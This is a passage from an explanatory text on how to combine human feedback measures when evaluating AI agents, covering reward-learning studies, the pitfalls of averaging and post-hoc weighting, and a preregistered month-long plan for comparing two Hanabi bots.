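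How the researchers combined the feedback also mattered. When they learned a separate reward from each kind and then averaged the rewards, the results were worse on all four tasks where they tried it, and the score was only 55 in the grid world with a cliff. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) had earlier averaged rewards from six kinds of simulated feedback. The average matched the best single kind on one simulated robot but did no better than a typical single kind on another. In preliminary tests, selected combinations did better than all six together.

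*MAVRL* tested the combination with corrupted data in two of the grid worlds. The combination kept at least 90% of its performance when the comparisons, ratings or stop signals were corrupted, but only 38% to 50% when the demonstrations were. Combining measures therefore offers little protection if the most influential one is wrong.

*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer benefit from combining signals. A user's edits to an AI's draft can be read in three ways. The edited version is an example of what the user wants, it is probably better than the original, and the amount of editing indicates how far off the draft was. The researchers trained separate versions of a writing assistant on these readings. During use, a program tried the versions and increasingly favoured those whose drafts needed the least editing, so it never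 had to average conflicting signals. Across a range of settings in two writing tasks, this did better than relying on one reading. But less editing was also the measure of success, so the tests don't show that users would have liked the assistant more.

All three studies used simulated people. In the simulations, one set of preferences produced all the feedback, so the central assumption behind combining measures, that they reflect the same preferences, was true by design. None of the studies tested whether combining real people's ratings, consequential choices and bodily signals predicts their preferences between agents better than the best single measure does.

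### When combining does harm

When two measures share the same bias, their agreement can look like independent confirmation. Suppose the developer in the earlier example adds a second questionnaire that also gives 0.8 and is 0.3 too high. The combined estimate rises from 0.51 to 0.61, when it should be 0.40, and the apparent probability that users prefer Blue rises to 98%. A decoder trained on people's questionnaire answers would cause the same problem.

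Averaging can also hide a conflict between measures. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's sadness about their conversations ending rose by 1.92 points a week, while their sense that the AI understood them fell by 1.70. The researchers treated both as signs of attachment. An average of the two would have risen by only about 0.1 points a week, and a developer would have concluded that almost nothing was changing.

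Precision weighting does not reveal conflicts between measures. If two equally precise measures read +2 and −2, the combined estimate is 0, with the same confidence as if both had read 0. The developer should compare the separate readings before combining them, and keep them separate if they differ by more than their errors can explain.

Finally, a researcher who chooses the weights after seeing the results is more likely to find a preference that doesn't exist. Suppose users like Red and Blue equally, and the researcher has three independent measures. The combined result will be statistically significant 5% of the time if the weights are fixed in advance, but about 21% of the time if the researcher picks whichever non-negative weights give the strongest result. The researcher can avoid this by fixing the weights beforehand or estimating them from a different group of people.

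### A plan for comparing two agents

The following plan compares Red and Blue as Hanabi partners, but a developer could adapt it to other agents. Its aim is to find out which bot people want to keep once they know both, and whether first impressions predict that preference.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* is a useful model. The researchers preregistered its five studies, recording their plans before they collected data. One study ended with people choosing between three systems. Another surveyed people who used one system for three weeks, with questions after every session, every week and at the end. In the plan here, the same people make a choice and also go through a longer period of use, so the developer can compare each person's first choice with their last.

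| When | What participants do | What the researcher learns |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first session | Answer questions about their experience with Hanabi and AI | How participants differed before meeting the bots |
| First session | Play four games with each bot, rating each one after its games | First impressions and scores |
| End of the first session | Rank Red, Blue and playing alone, then play for 20 more minutes | A first choice with consequences |
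| Weeks 1 and 2 | Play at home with one bot each week, and rate it at the end of the week | Opinions after equal experience |
| Weeks 3 and 4 | Play with either bot, or not at all, for the same pay | Free use |
| End of week 4 | Rate both bots again and choose one to keep for another month | The choice that decides which bot to release |

People rate how much they like each bot, how skilled they think it is and how clearly it displays the cards. The display is identical for both bots, so any difference in the clarity rating suggests a halo effect. In week 4, people also place ten small bets on which bot will score higher with other players. The ratings, free games and bets together let the researcher run the check that Campbell and Fiske proposed. The plan leaves out bodily signals because they would add cost and probably little precision.

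Half the participants meet Red first and the other half meet Blue first, and each person meets the bots in the opposite order at home. The bots have neutral names and respond at the same speed. The person running the sessions doesn't know which bot the team prefers. A random half of the participants make their first choice before rating the second bot, to test whether filling in the ratings changes the choice.

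After people rank their three options, a computer draws two and gives each person the one they ranked higher. This gives people a reason to rank all three honestly. Pay doesn't depend on points, so that people choose the bot they enjoy.

**Number of people.** The developer decides beforehand that a 60–40 split is the smallest worth acting on. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 200 people. That is also enough to detect a difference of about 0.3 points in the ratings, if the differences between each person's two ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 89% of people completed the four weeks, so the developer should recruit about 226.

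**Analysis.** The researcher first reports the share of people who chose each bot at the end, with a 95% interval. Some people will have dropped out, so the report should also show what the shares would be if they had all chosen the less popular bot. For example, if 201 of 226 people finish and 121 of them choose Blue, Blue's share is 60%, but it would be 54% if the 25 who dropped out had all chosen the other bot. The researcher then reports the ratings at each stage, with separate figures for the first bot each person met.

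The researcher combines the ratings and choices only if they pass the check. The combined model uses first-session results to predict final choices, and the researcher tests it on people whose data weren't used to fit it. If it predicts better than the first choices or the ratings alone, the developer can use it to shorten later studies of similar bots. The model doesn't affect the decision about Red and Blue.

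In the table below, a bot leads if the 95% interval excludes a tie.

| Result | What it would justify |
|---|---|
| Blue leads in the first ratings, first choices and final choices | Releasing Blue, and saying that people like these participants prefer it both at first and after a month |
| Blue leads in the first session but not at the end | Using Blue where people will meet an agent only once or twice, without claiming that the preference lasts |
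| Red leads in the first session and Blue leads at the end | Releasing Blue for regular players, and no longer relying on short tests for bots like these |
| Red has higher ratings throughout, but Blue leads in the final choices | Releasing Blue, without saying that people rate it more highly, and asking them what the ratings missed |
| The interval for the final choices includes 50% and lies between 40% and 60% | Saying that neither bot has a large advantage, and offering both if individuals have stable favourites |
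| The interval includes 50% but also a share above 60% or below 40% | No decision without more data |
| Most people rank playing alone above both bots | Reconsidering whether the game needs a bot |
| Blue leads in the final choices, but people score much worse with it | Saying that people prefer Blue, and deciding separately whether the lower scores matter |

A developer who can't wait a month could stop after the first session. The ratings and first choices would show which bot makes the better first impression, but not which one people will want to keep.
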